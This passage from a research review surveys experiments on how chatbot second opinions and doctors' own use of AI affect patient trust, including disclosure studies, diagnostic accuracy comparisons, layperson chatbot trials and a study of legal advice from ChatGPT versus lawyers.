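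The researchers would have to compare people by the group they were assigned to, including those who never opened the chatbot. Comparing only those who used it would bring back the problem that people choose whether to use it. The trial would still measure the average effect of having a chatbot, not the effect of a disagreement, because disagreements would arise more often in difficult cases. Vignette experiments would still be useful for measuring the effect of a disagreement.

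The main practical obstacle to a trial is that researchers can't stop the comparison group from using ChatGPT. If everyone offered the chatbot used it and nobody else did, a trial would need about 1,570 people in each of its two main groups to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 0.1 standard deviation change in trust. If 70 percent of one group and 20 percent of the other used one, the measured effect would be half as large and the trial would need almost 6,300 people in each group. With the 17 percent uptake of the Sichuan trial, it would need about 54,000 in each group. The Sichuan trial had about 5,800 visits in each group, so even if every patient had answered questions about trust, it could have reliably detected only an effect of about 0.3 standard deviations or more.

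## Experiments on doctors who use AI themselves

AI can also affect trust when doctors use it themselves. A patient who has never used a chatbot may think less of a doctor who consults one, because the doctor seems unsure or too willing to let a machine do the thinking. In the experiment by Chen, Sun and colleagues, participants found the doctor lazier when an AI confirmed the doctor's advice. But every doctor in that experiment consulted AI, so it couldn't show whether consulting AI reduces trust in a doctor. Testing that requires comparing a doctor who uses AI with an otherwise identical doctor who doesn't.

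### Mentioning AI in an advertisement or a profile

*Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2025) reports an experiment conducted in January 2025 with 1,276 American adults. The researchers showed each person one of four versions, chosen at random, of an invented advertisement for a family doctor, like those on social media or billboards. One version didn't mention AI, and the other three said the doctor used it for administration, diagnosis and treatment, respectively. Participants then rated the doctor from 1 to 5.

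| | Competence | Trustworthiness | Empathy | Willingness to make an appointment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of AI | 3.85 | 3.88 | 4.00 | 3.61 |
| AI for administration | 3.71 | 3.66 | 3.80 | 3.32 |
| AI for diagnosis | 3.66 | 3.62 | 3.82 | 3.16 |
| AI for treatment | 3.58 | 3.61 | 3.72 | 3.15 |

Every mention of AI lowered every rating, and the differences between the three uses of AI were small enough to be due to chance.

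Reis and colleagues call the effects relatively small. People who read that a doctor used AI for diagnosis rated the doctor's trustworthiness 0.26 points, or 0.3 standard deviations, lower than people who read nothing about AI. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one who had read nothing about AI would give the higher rating about 58 percent of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50 percent if there were no effect. Willingness to make an appointment fell further, by 0.4 standard deviations when the doctor used AI for diagnosis or treatment, but all the averages stayed above the midpoint of the scale.

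AI for administrative work lowered doctors' perceived trustworthiness almost as much as diagnostic AI did. This result is harder to explain than the others, because software that handles paperwork can't misdiagnose anyone and might even leave the doctor more time for patients. Participants may have worried about their data or simply disliked the mention of AI. The experiment also had no advertisement for a doctor with some other new technology, such as a better scanner, so part of the drop could come from advertising equipment at all.

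Chen and Cui (2025), in *Impact of AI-Assisted Diagnosis on American Patients' Trust*, found a larger effect. In June 2024 they asked 1,762 Americans to imagine having moderate symptoms and considering a visit to "Doctor M", who had average experience and expertise. One group read nothing about AI, while the others read that the doctor used AI, such as ChatGPT, either not at all, moderately or extensively. On a scale from 0 to 1, participants' intention to consult the doctor averaged 0.50 when the profile didn't mention AI, 0.63 when it said the doctor didn't use AI, 0.34 for moderate use and about 0.30 for extensive use. Participants also had less trust in the doctor who used AI, both as a professional and as a person.

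In the main analysis, the gap between the two groups whose doctor used AI and the other two groups combined is about 0.24. About a quarter of that gap is due to the popularity of the doctor who avoided AI. The doctor who used AI scored 0.16 to 0.20 lower than the doctor whose profile didn't mention it, equivalent to 0.6 to 0.8 points on a five-point scale. That is still more than the 0.45 points that the doctor in the advertisement lost for using diagnostic AI.

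The mention of ChatGPT may explain some of the difference. Chen and Cui suggest that patients may question the judgement of a doctor who relies on a chatbot not designed for medicine. Patients can also use ChatGPT at home, so a doctor who uses it heavily may not seem to offer much more. Participants knew almost nothing else about Doctor M and weren't told how accurate the AI was.

The drop was similar across age groups, education levels and political parties, but it was smaller among people who often used AI themselves. At the time, a third of participants said they didn't use AI frequently at all, and only 17 percent used it very or extremely frequently. If using AI makes people more comfortable with doctors who do the same, the penalty should have shrunk since then. But frequent users may have liked AI before they started using it. People who said they knew a lot about AI actually penalised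 the doctor slightly more, although the difference could be due to chance.

### Computer aids before chatbots

People thought less of doctors who used computers to help with diagnosis long before ChatGPT. In *Patients Derogate Physicians Who Use a Computer-Assisted Diagnostic Aid* (Arkes, Shaffer and Medow, 2007), students imagined having a possible broken ankle or blood clot. They rated the doctor's diagnostic ability highest when the doctor used no computer aid, even compared with using one developed at a prestigious medical center. The researchers got the same result from 74 patients in a clinic waiting room and even from 131 medical students.

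To test whether people simply think less of a doctor who needs help, Shaffer, Probst and colleagues (2013), in *Why Do Patients Derogate Physicians Who Use a Computer-Based Diagnostic Support System?*, compared a doctor who worked alone, one who used a computer, and one who asked an expert colleague for advice. People rated the doctor who worked alone significantly higher than the one who used a computer, but not significantly higher than the one who asked a colleague. They therefore seem to have objected to the machine, though they may also have assumed that an expert colleague gives better advice than a program they have never heard of.

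People may also give the computer some of the credit when a doctor is right and some of the blame when the doctor is wrong. *How the UK public views the use of diagnostic decision aids* (Nurek and Kostopoulou, 2023) describes earlier experiments in which students judged a doctor's correct decision less favorably if the doctor had followed a computer's advice. But when following the advice led to a missed diagnosis, students considered the doctor less negligent than one who had no aid. If people divide credit and blame this way, a doctor who uses AI could look less impressive but no less honest or caring. That doesn't fit the advertisement experiment well, because ratings of the doctor's empathy fell too.

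Later research was more favorable to computer aids. In their own experiment, Nurek and Kostopoulou asked 730 British adults to imagine seeing a doctor about stomach pain and constipation. The doctor consulted a program, approved by the National Health Service, that recommended a test to rule out a serious disease. Participants were 14 to 20 points more satisfied on a 100-point scale when the doctor followed the recommendation, and only 6 percent thought doctors should never use such programs. But every doctor in the experiment used the program, so the researchers couldn't detect a penalty for using it. Following the advice also meant ordering a test, and many people like being tested, as participants did in Madanay and colleagues' lung-scan experiment.

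The older aids were specialised programs that patients rarely saw. "AI" now refers to both these programs and the chatbot on a patient's phone, so a doctor who mentions it could mean either. If researchers tell participants only that a doctor uses AI, the participants have to imagine the details.

### What the AI does and when the doctor looks at it

*Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* (Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues, 2026) reports two German experiments that were more specific about how the doctor used AI. Participants imagined four appointments with an eye doctor, including an emergency with a detached retina and a follow-up for glaucoma. In some versions, AI only highlighted features in images of the retina. In others, it also suggested a diagnosis. The doctor always made the final decision, and participants didn't learn whether the AI had agreed.

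In the first experiment, with 489 people, trust in the doctor's decisions averaged 5.28 out of 7 without AI, 5.37 when AI highlighted features and 5.00 when AI suggested a diagnosis. Only the last figure differed reliably from the others. Participants explained that a diagnosis should take the whole patient into account and that a wrong suggestion could sway the doctor. Several wanted the doctor to form an opinion before seeing the AI's answer.

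A second experiment with 570 people tested this idea. In half of the versions with AI, the doctor studied the images and the AI's output together. In the other half, the doctor assessed the images and told the patient the result before using the AI. The table shows average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | Trust in the decisions | Trustworthiness of the doctor | Willingness to follow the advice |
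|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5.17 | 5.28 | 5.54 |
| AI highlights features, viewed together with the images | 5.51 | 5.51 | 5.89 |
| AI highlights features, viewed after the doctor's assessment | 5.54 | 5.51 | 5.84 |
| AI suggests a diagnosis, viewed together with the images | 4.87 | 4.86 | 5.38 |
| AI suggests a diagnosis, viewed after the doctor's assessment | 5.35 | 5.36 | 5.67 |

AI that suggested a diagnosis again reduced trust in the doctor, but only when the doctor looked at the suggestion and the images together instead of making a judgment before seeing the suggestion. AI that highlighted features increased trust in the decisions compared with no AI, though this benefit is less certain because the first experiment found no reliable sign of it.

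Participants therefore seem to have objected to a doctor whose opinion might really be the AI's, rather than to AI as such. A doctor who forms an opinion before consulting the AI gives the patient something closer to two independent opinions. But the doctor in these versions also spoke to the patient before consulting the AI, so some of the benefit could come from better communication. Judging first also takes longer, which would use up some of the time that AI is supposed to save.

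Willingness to follow the advice changed less than trust did. In the first experiment, it didn't differ reliably between any of the groups. In the second, it was not significantly lower for the doctor who viewed the AI's diagnosis together with the images than for the doctor without AI. In the advertisement experiment, however, people's willingness to book fell more than their trust. This makes sense if people's willingness to rely on a doctor depends on their alternatives. Someone looking at an advertisement can easily choose another family doctor, but someone who has just heard that their retina is detached has good reason to accept treatment whatever they think of the software. Schaffernak and colleagues also note that willingness was high in every group, which left little room for differences.

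Their participants averaged about 25 years old, and most were employees studying part-time. *The Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Patient-Physician Trust*, an earlier Dutch experiment, involved older patients. In April 2019, 398 current and former patients of a hospital in Utrecht answered its questions. Half imagined being the parent of a newborn in intensive care with a possible blood infection, and half imagined having rheumatoid arthritis. In some versions, the doctor recommended treatment with the help of an AI system that predicted infections or arthritis flare-ups.

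Using AI made no reliable difference to trust overall in either case. For the newborn, typical ratings of the doctor's integrity were 6.0 out of 7 with AI and 6.3 without, a difference that could be due to chance. But each group had only about 90 to 110 people, too few to reliably detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, so the result doesn't contradict the American experiments. Women rated the newborn's doctor lower for competence and integrity when AI was involved, while men didn't. This may be a real difference, but the researchers examined five characteristics in two cases, and one or two of that many comparisons are likely to look significant by chance.

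The medical specialty may also matter. Riedl, Hogeterp and Reuter (2024), in *Do patients prefer a human doctor, artificial intelligence, or a blend*, surveyed 1,183 people in German-speaking countries in 2022, before ChatGPT was widely known. On average, people preferred a doctor alone to a doctor with a chatbot, and preferred either to a chatbot alone. Reactions to the doctor with a chatbot differed noticeably between psychiatry and the other specialties, which were cardiology, orthopedics and dermatology. Every participant read all 12 versions of the appointment, so they could easily notice that the study was comparing doctors with and without AI.

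### How much the AI's accuracy matters

People may dislike unspecified AI because they don't expect it to be very good. Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, told people how well the AI performed and who had approved it. They asked 3,000 American adults to imagine going to a medical facility with a rash, where an AI would analyse a photograph and suggest a diagnosis. Each participant saw six pairs of visits and chose one visit from each pair. This was a conjoint experiment, meaning that the researchers randomly varied several features of each visit to estimate how much each feature affected people's choices.

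Accuracy had the largest effect. People would have chosen a visit about 63 percent of the time if the AI was more accurate than a specialist and about 31 percent of the time if it was less accurate than a general practitioner, a difference of 32.5 percentage points. The presence of a clinician added 18.4 points, approval by the US Food and Drug Administration added 11.1, and certification by the local hospital added 7.8. Ratings of trust in the diagnosis followed a similar pattern. According to Wighton (2026), in *Medical AI*, the most accurate AI scored 0.68 points higher than the least accurate on a five-point scale.

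Accuracy had the largest effect, but much of that came from people avoiding AI that was worse than a general practitioner. Improving the AI from the level of a general practitioner to better than a specialist added only about 13 points, less than having a clinician present did. So people still valued having a human there when the AI was good.

Every visit in this experiment involved AI, so the experiment can't show whether people would have preferred a doctor who didn't use it. Bracic and colleagues also asked about trust in the diagnosis, not in the clinician. Still, their results suggest that the penalty in the other experiments might have been smaller if participants had known the doctor was using an accurate, approved system. Patients rarely have this information, and explaining it would take up part of a ten-minute appointment.

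### An invented doctor and one's own

As in the experiments on disagreement, the doctors were fictional, so participants had no history with them. Schaffernak and colleagues set their appointments at an unfamiliar clinic, or while the regular doctor was away, so that participants wouldn't think of their own doctors.

A good history with doctors may make patients more accepting of AI. *Patient Perspectives on Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Powered Tools in Prostate Cancer Diagnostics* is an interview study at a hospital that used AI. Patients who had been treated well in the past trusted the staff to act in their interests, and this trust seemed to extend to the technology. Such patients might barely react to a mention of AI. Patients without a regular doctor are more like the people who read about Doctor M.

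The experiments also made AI unusually noticeable. In the American studies, it was the only thing that differed between versions of a short text. In real care, patients may never hear about it. Three eye doctors interviewed for *Sociotechnical influences on the adoption and use of AI-enabled clinical decision support* said their patients didn't know they had used AI, because the software ran in the background. Even in the first experiment by Schaffernak and colleagues, 15 percent of respondents couldn't correctly say how the doctor had used AI, and the researchers left them out of the main analysis.

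So far, doctors' use of AI has probably reduced trust less than these results suggest, because many patients don't notice it. That could change as more doctors tell their patients. But if nearly every doctor used AI, patients would no longer be comparing doctors who use it with doctors who don't. They might stop caring, or think a little less of the whole profession. An experiment with a single advertisement can't show which is more likely.

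### Whether to tell patients

*Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* (Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues, 2025) separated the effect of using AI from the effect of disclosing it. In late 2023, 1,455 people from a panel made up mostly of patients at Duke University Health System in North Carolina took part in the study, which showed them replies to invented patient messages. The messages concerned a prescription refill, a side effect and a scan that might show cancer. Doctors had written some of the replies, and an early version of ChatGPT had written the rest, with small corrections by doctors. The researchers labelled replies as written by a human, as written by AI or not at all, regardless of who had written them.

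On a five-point scale, people were 0.30 points more satisfied with the AI's replies than with human ones, and the AI's replies made them feel more cared for. But regardless of who wrote a reply, people were 0.13 points less satisfied when it was labeled as AI-written than when it was labeled as human-written, and 0.09 points less satisfied than when it had no label. The seriousness of the topic made no clear difference.

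The two effects seemed to be independent, so we can add them. An honestly labelled reply written by AI should score about 0.17 points higher than an honestly labelled reply written by a doctor. Patients would then be more satisfied with open use of AI than with no AI at all. The dilemma is that a doctor could score higher still by using AI without disclosing it. The study also didn't measure trust in the doctor, which is different from satisfaction with a message.

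Keeping quiet about AI use is riskier if patients may find out. *The transparency dilemma*, by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, reports 13 experiments outside medicine. People were trusted less when they disclosed using AI, and less still when someone else exposed it. Trust fell even when the disclosure said a human had checked the AI's work (Ober, 2025, *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*).

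There is little evidence about how patients react when they find out that their doctor has used AI. *Generative AI as Third Agent* mentions a patient who was disappointed to discover that she had been talking to a chatbot, and treats the effects of disclosing or hiding AI use as an open question. An experiment could compare participants who learn about the AI from the doctor with participants who discover it later in their medical records.

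Trust alone is a poor guide to what doctors should do, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that telling patients about AI use lowers their trust in a doctor by 0.25 points, roughly the effect in the advertisement experiment, and that patients who discover hidden use trust the doctor 0.75 points less. Hiding it then loses less trust on average unless more than a third of patients find out, so a doctor who cares only about being trusted should say nothing if few ever will. By O'Neill's standard, though, the trust this preserves is badly placed, because patients would trust the doctor less if they knew. Cavalier and colleagues argue for disclosure on similar grounds, saying that patients have a right to know where information about their care comes from.

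Patients disagree about how much they want to know about AI in their care. Stroud, Minteer and colleagues (2025), in *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence*, held online focus groups with 42 American patients, and two-thirds considered it important to be told about every use of AI in their care. In *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, one patient compared the doctor to a plumber, whose choice of tools didn't interest him, while another wanted to know because AI would have influenced the doctor's opinion. Jackson (2026), in *AI and Patient Trust in Health Care*, calls for specific guidelines on informed consent.

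How much trust doctors lose by disclosing that they use AI also depends on how they use it. Doctors who reach their own view before consulting AI, as some did in the second German experiment, may lose little trust by telling their patients.

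## Whether people's trust follows who is right

When a chatbot contradicts a doctor, whether the patient should trust the doctor less depends on which of them is usually right in such cases. Patients' trust can track accuracy only if they can tell who is more accurate. AI now does better than doctors at diagnosing difficult cases from written records. But in the largest trial, members of the public using a chatbot did much worse than the same AI did alone, and people seem to judge medical advice largely by how it reads and who supposedly wrote it.

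### Diagnosing from records and from patients

In October 2026 Microsoft published a test of MAI-DxO, a system in which AI plays a panel of doctors who propose diagnoses, ask for more information and order tests. ICT&health's *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (2026) reports that the test used 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and 325 emergency department records. Doctors and AI began each case with a few details and had to request the rest. MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83.2 percent of the journal's cases, while general doctors with reference works diagnosed 36.1 percent. Doctors without reference works diagnosed 22 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026).

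The journal's cases are a harsh test for a general doctor, who would normally call in a specialist, and Microsoft didn't test teams of specialists. On more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80.3 percent and doctors 46.8 percent, which narrowed the gap from 47 points to 34. Another AI program supplied the test results and answers from the records, so nobody had to examine a patient or draw out an embarrassing symptom.

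An April 2026 study in *Science* compared OpenAI's o1 model with two experienced doctors at diagnosing 76 real emergency patients in Boston from their records. All three saw only what hospital staff had written down at each stage of a patient's care. At the first stage, when staff decide how urgent a case is, o1 gave the right diagnosis or one very close to it in 67.1 percent of cases, compared with 50.0 and 55.3 percent for the doctors, according to the medical reference service epocrates. That is 51 patients for o1 and 42 for the better doctor, so chance could explain part of the difference.

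The doctors also narrowed the gap as more information arrived. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study with 79 cases, reported that o1's lead over the better doctor shrank from 11 points at the first stage to 4 points when patients were admitted. The researchers stress in Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) that o1 worked from text alone, whereas doctors also use images, sounds and nonverbal cues. o1 also depended on staff who had met the patient to decide what to write down.

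AI did not clearly outperform doctors when patients described their own symptoms to it. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, 100 people talked to an AI called AMIE before a clinic appointment, and its list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90 percent of cases. Evaluators who didn't know which list came from AI rated AMIE's diagnoses and the clinic doctors' about equally, but they found the doctors' treatment plans more practical and cost-effective.

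That comparison wasn't fully independent, because the clinic had given the doctors AMIE's suggestions before the appointment. The doctors may have improved their own lists by reading AMIE's, or settled on one of its suggestions as the final diagnosis. The study also excluded emergencies, pregnant patients and mental health complaints. EconoTimes reports that Microsoft plans a study with the same Boston hospital in which doctors will assess patients independently of MAI-DxO.

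People at home often need to know how urgent a problem is more than they need a diagnosis. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports how a consumer tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026 handled 60 written cases. The tool recognised classic emergencies such as strokes, but in 52 percent of the emergencies it recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. For example, it advised people with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, to seek care within 24 to 48 hours. A patient who trusted that advice over a doctor's instruction to go to hospital could die.

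Most of the models in these studies are old for late 2026. AMIE ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Microsoft first reported results for MAI-DxO in 2025, using OpenAI's o3. OpenAI released o1 at the end of 2024, which one of the *Science* study's researchers calls "ancient history" in Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Outperformed Doctors at Diagnosing*. The leading chatbots now use much stronger models, so these results probably understate how well AI can diagnose a written case. They are weaker evidence of what a patient gets from using AI at home.

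### When a layperson asks the questions

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when ordinary people use a chatbot to decide what to do about symptoms. They randomly assigned 1,298 British adults to use one of three AI models or whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or their own knowledge. Participants read up to two of ten medical scenarios, listed conditions that might explain the symptoms, and chose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Doctors had already agreed on the right answers.

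When given the full scenarios, the models alone named at least one relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5 percent. People without a chatbot did better than those using one, with 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. The models alone chose the right course of action in 56.3 percent of cases, while people using them did so in fewer than 44.2 percent, about the same as people without a chatbot.

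Part of the problem was that people left out details. The researchers read 30 conversations closely and found that 16 began with incomplete information. The person mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those. Across all the conversations, the models mentioned a relevant condition 66 to 73 percent of the time, well below their rate when given the full scenario.

People then ignored many of the correct suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0 percent were correct. People's final lists averaged 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7 percent were correct. Picking from the suggestions at random would have given about 34 percent, so people could barely tell the good suggestions from the bad. One participant explained a choice by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident".

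The models were also inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. The AI told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

This affects how a sensible patient should respond to a disagreement. Suppose again that a doctor is right 85 percent of the time, and the doctor and the chatbot err independently and never make the same mistake. If the chatbot is right 95 percent of the time, the doctor is right in only 22 percent of their disagreements. But if a patient using the chatbot gets the right answer only 35 percent of the time, the doctor is right in 79 percent of disagreements. The trial's results don't translate exactly into these figures, because it accepted any relevant condition on a list. Still, a patient who has read that AI is 95 percent accurate could easily lose trust in a doctor who was right.

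Bean and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, all from 2024. A newer chatbot that asks about missing symptoms, as AMIE does, should lose less information. Participants also imagined an illness from a written description, whereas real patients can answer questions about how they feel. But better models may not solve the whole problem, because people also have to recognise a good suggestion and act on it.

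The researchers also replaced the participants with AI programs that played patients. These simulated patients did better than real people, and the two sets of results were only weakly related. Simulated tests like Microsoft's may therefore be a poor guide to what happens when someone with chest pain uses a chatbot.

### Telling accurate answers from inaccurate ones

*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people can recognise bad medical advice. The researchers collected 150 questions and doctors' answers from HealthTap, an online health service, and had GPT-3, a model older than ChatGPT, answer the same questions. Four doctors assessed the AI's answers. The researchers classed the 44 percent that most of the doctors doubted or rejected as less accurate, and the other 56 percent as highly accurate. In one experiment,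 96 people rated a mixture of answers without knowing who had written them.

| | Considered valid | Trustworthiness (1–5) | Would follow the advice (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' answers | 81% | 3.85 | 3.68 |
| More accurate AI answers | 95% | 4.26 | 4.00 |
| Less accurate AI answers | 87% | 4.06 | 3.85 |

People trusted the more accurate AI answers significantly more than the doctors' answers. They trusted the less accurate AI answers about as much as the doctors' answers, and only 0.2 points less than the more accurate ones. In another experiment, participants guessed whether a doctor or AI had written each answer. They were right about half the time, no better than chance, yet rated their confidence at nearly 4 out of 5.

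The study is weaker evidence of misplaced trust than its title suggests. The doctors who assessed the AI's answers seem to have known that AI wrote them. When six other doctors compared the AI's answers with the HealthTap doctors' without knowing the source, they found no significant difference in accuracy. Some of the "less accurate" answers may therefore have been no worse than the doctors', in which case participants were right to rate them similarly. GPT-3 also made many more mistakes than current models do, although current models word their mistakes more fluently, which may make them harder to spot.

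Explanations don't necessarily help people spot an AI's mistakes. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, 623 laypeople and 153 primary care doctors diagnosed skin conditions with help from AI. When a language model explained the AI's suggestion, laypeople became more accurate if the suggestion was right and less accurate if it was wrong. Experienced doctors benefited in both cases, presumably because they knew enough to find the flaw in a bad explanation. Both groups did worse with a wrong suggestion if they saw it before forming their own opinion.

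A chatbot's explanations may not let patients judge a diagnosis for themselves, because an explanation can make a mistake more convincing to someone who lacks the knowledge to check it.

### The label and the text

Experiments on how people judge AI's medical advice seem to contradict each other. In some, people prefer AI's answers to doctors', while in others they think less of advice because it comes from AI.

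In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) showed 2,280 people identical advice on topics such as giving up smoking and having a colonoscopy. They told some participants that a doctor had written it, others that AI had, and the rest that a doctor had worked with AI. People rated the advice as less reliable and less empathetic if they thought AI was involved, even alongside a doctor. In the first of two experiments, perceived reliability dropped by just under 0.3 standard deviations. In the second, people were also less willing to follow the advice.

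But the label didn't affect people's interest in the service. The researchers offered participants in the second experiment a link to the platform that had supposedly produced the advice, and about 19 percent saved it whether they thought the platform used doctors or AI. People may be willing to try a source they consider less reliable, which fits the surveys in which many recent AI users distrusted the answers they got.

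In these experiments, everyone read the same text and only the label differed, so the results show the label's effect. Other studies hide the source and compare answers that doctors and AI wrote, which tests the text itself. The two sets of results are compatible if people like what AI writes but dislike being told that AI wrote it.

Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, tested both at once. Each of 1,454 American adults read a real patient's question from an online forum and one answer, written by either a doctor or ChatGPT. The researchers told some participants that the author was a doctor and others that it was a chatbot, regardless of who had written the answer. The table shows how much participants trusted the answers on a scale from 1 to 5.

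| | Labelled as a doctor's | Labelled as a chatbot's |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a doctor | 3.12 | 2.76 |
| Written by ChatGPT | 3.94 | 3.58 |

People trusted ChatGPT's text 0.82 points more than the doctors' text under either label. Labelling either text as a doctor's raised trust by only 0.36 points, so an honestly labelled chatbot answer scored 0.46 points higher than an honestly labelled doctor's answer. Two smaller experiments by Sun, Ma and colleagues (2025), with 142 and 40 participants, showed the same pattern. So did the Duke study of replies to patients' messages, which measured satisfaction rather than trust.

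The effect of the label is less certain than the effect of the text. Ruben and colleagues recruited 2,484 people but dropped those who failed checks, including anyone who couldn't say who had supposedly written the answer. That left 978 people who saw the doctor label and 476 who saw the chatbot label. If the groups started out equal in size, the study kept about four in five people who saw the doctor label but fewer than two in five who saw the chatbot label. The remaining groups may therefore have differed in how carefully they read or how they felt about AI. The comparison between texts is safer because, within each label, similar numbers of people read each text.

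The doctors were also at a disadvantage because they were answering strangers on a forum. Research assistants who didn't know who had written each answer rated how hurried it seemed on a scale from 1 to 3. The doctors' answers averaged 2.42 and ChatGPT's 1.11. ChatGPT's answers also contained more reassurance and paid more attention to what the patient had said. A patient's own doctor, talking face to face, might do much better.

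Ruben and colleagues didn't check which answers were medically correct, so participants may have trusted better answers or merely kinder ones. Neither an answer's label nor its manner is a good guide to whether it is right. Someone who distrusts everything from AI will reject good advice, and someone who trusts whatever sounds patient and thorough will accept some bad advice. An abrupt doctor could lose trust to an attentive chatbot even when the doctor is right and the chatbot is wrong.

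### Whether AI could make doctors less reliable

These comparisons treat doctors' accuracy as fixed. But AI could change how good doctors are, and if it made them worse, patients would be right to trust them less.

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centers that introduced AI to highlight possible growths. They compared the examinations doctors did without AI in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before and 22.4 percent of 648 patients after. If AI caused the drop, the doctors had come to depend on it within three months.

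Other explanations are possible, because the study had no comparison centers that never introduced AI. Doctors may have been busier in the second period, or their patients may have had fewer adenomas. Three months also seems a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have become less attentive when the AI was off, which might be easier to reverse.

Another reply is that doctors' skill at working without AI matters less if AI is always available. In most randomised trials, doctors have found more adenomas with AI than without it, so a patient might be better off with a doctor who depends on AI than with one who has never used it. This is true only while the software is running and performing well. A doctor who has lost the habit of looking carefully may also be less likely to notice what the AI misses.

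Doctors may also accept AI's mistakes. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports an experiment in which 46 doctors who assess skin problems made 736 pairs of decisions with access to an AI that cited its sources. The researchers didn't tell them in the invitation that some of its answers or citations were wrong. The doctors became more accurate overall but sometimes relied on the AI when they shouldn't have. The AI was right on 86.4 percent of the questions eligible for the experiment. When an AI is right that often, doctors can gain more from its correct answers than they lose from its mistakes, but a patient is still worse off when it misleads a doctor who would have been right without it.

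In other studies, doctors have relied on AI too little. Brodeur and colleagues compare their results with an earlier experiment in which doctors diagnosed six written cases. The typical score was 74 percent for doctors with conventional resources and 76 percent for doctors who could also use GPT-4, even though GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. Shekar and colleagues found a related bias. Doctors who knew which answers came from AI rated those answers as less accurate, while doctors who didn't know saw no significant difference.

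Doctors who learn to use AI well could deserve more trust than they do now. But if doctors and patients consult the same models, they will share more mistakes, and a chatbot's agreement with a doctor will reassure patients more than it should.

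## Lawyers, teachers, scientists and other professionals

Patients usually can't tell whether advice from a doctor or a chatbot is right. Clients of other professionals may find this easier or harder to judge. Someone who pays a programmer to repair a website can see whether it works, but someone who asks a lawyer whether a contract is binding may never find out unless there is a dispute. Professions also differ in how much harm a mistake can do, whether client and professional will meet again, and whether the law stops other people from doing the work. Any of these differences could limit how well the findings about doctors apply to other professions.

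Most relevant research outside medicine consists of short experiments. Few are about people who check a professional's advice with a chatbot, and many more are about professionals who use AI themselves.

### Whether clients can check the advice

Legal advice is about as hard for a layperson to check as a diagnosis. Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024), in *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers*, tested whether people in Britain would rather act on advice from a lawyer or from ChatGPT. They wrote 18 short problems about traffic, planning and property law, inspired by questions on an online forum, and got one answer to each from a specialist lawyer and one from ChatGPT. In the first experiment, 100 people each read nine answers from each source and rated from 1 to 9 how confident they would feel acting on them. Half knew the source of each answer.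 In the second experiment, 78 other people rated the answers without knowing the source.

| | ChatGPT's advice | Lawyers' advice |
|---|---|---|
| Source hidden, first experiment | 7.23 | 6.74 |
| Source hidden, second experiment | 7.08 | 6.82 |
| Source stated, first experiment | 7.42 | 7.30 |

People who didn't know the source were more confident about acting on ChatGPT's advice than on the lawyers'. Among those who did know, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The lawyers' answers scored 0.56 points higher when the source was labelled, and ChatGPT's scored 0.19 points higher. Labelling therefore seems to have helped the lawyers without hurting ChatGPT. But each group had only 50 people, and the evidence that knowing the source narrowed the gap was barely statistically significant.

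In a third experiment, 110 people tried to tell lawyers' answers from ChatGPT's. Given one of each, they would typically have picked out the lawyer's 59 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Some people in the earlier experiments may therefore have suspected that an answer came from ChatGPT and preferred it anyway.

ChatGPT's answers averaged 124 words and the lawyers' 170, but ChatGPT's were harder to read. Schneiders and colleagues suggest that people may have mistaken complexity for quality. The lawyers were also at a disadvantage because they rarely give clients one-paragraph answers. Only three lawyers took part, so their personal styles could have affected the results.

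The researchers didn't check whether the advice was correct, and in one published example ChatGPT and the lawyer disagree. A homeowner said the council had rejected a metal fence and insisted on plain timber. ChatGPT advised complying. The lawyer replied that a fence within the height rules needs no planning permission, whatever its material or color, unless the building is listed or the area is protected. A homeowner who saw only ChatGPT's answer might give up a fence they were entitled to build.

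Each participant saw only one answer to each problem, so nobody had to choose between a lawyer and ChatGPT. The experiments therefore don't show whether people trust a lawyer less when a chatbot disagrees. Madanay and colleagues tested this kind of disagreement with a radiologist.

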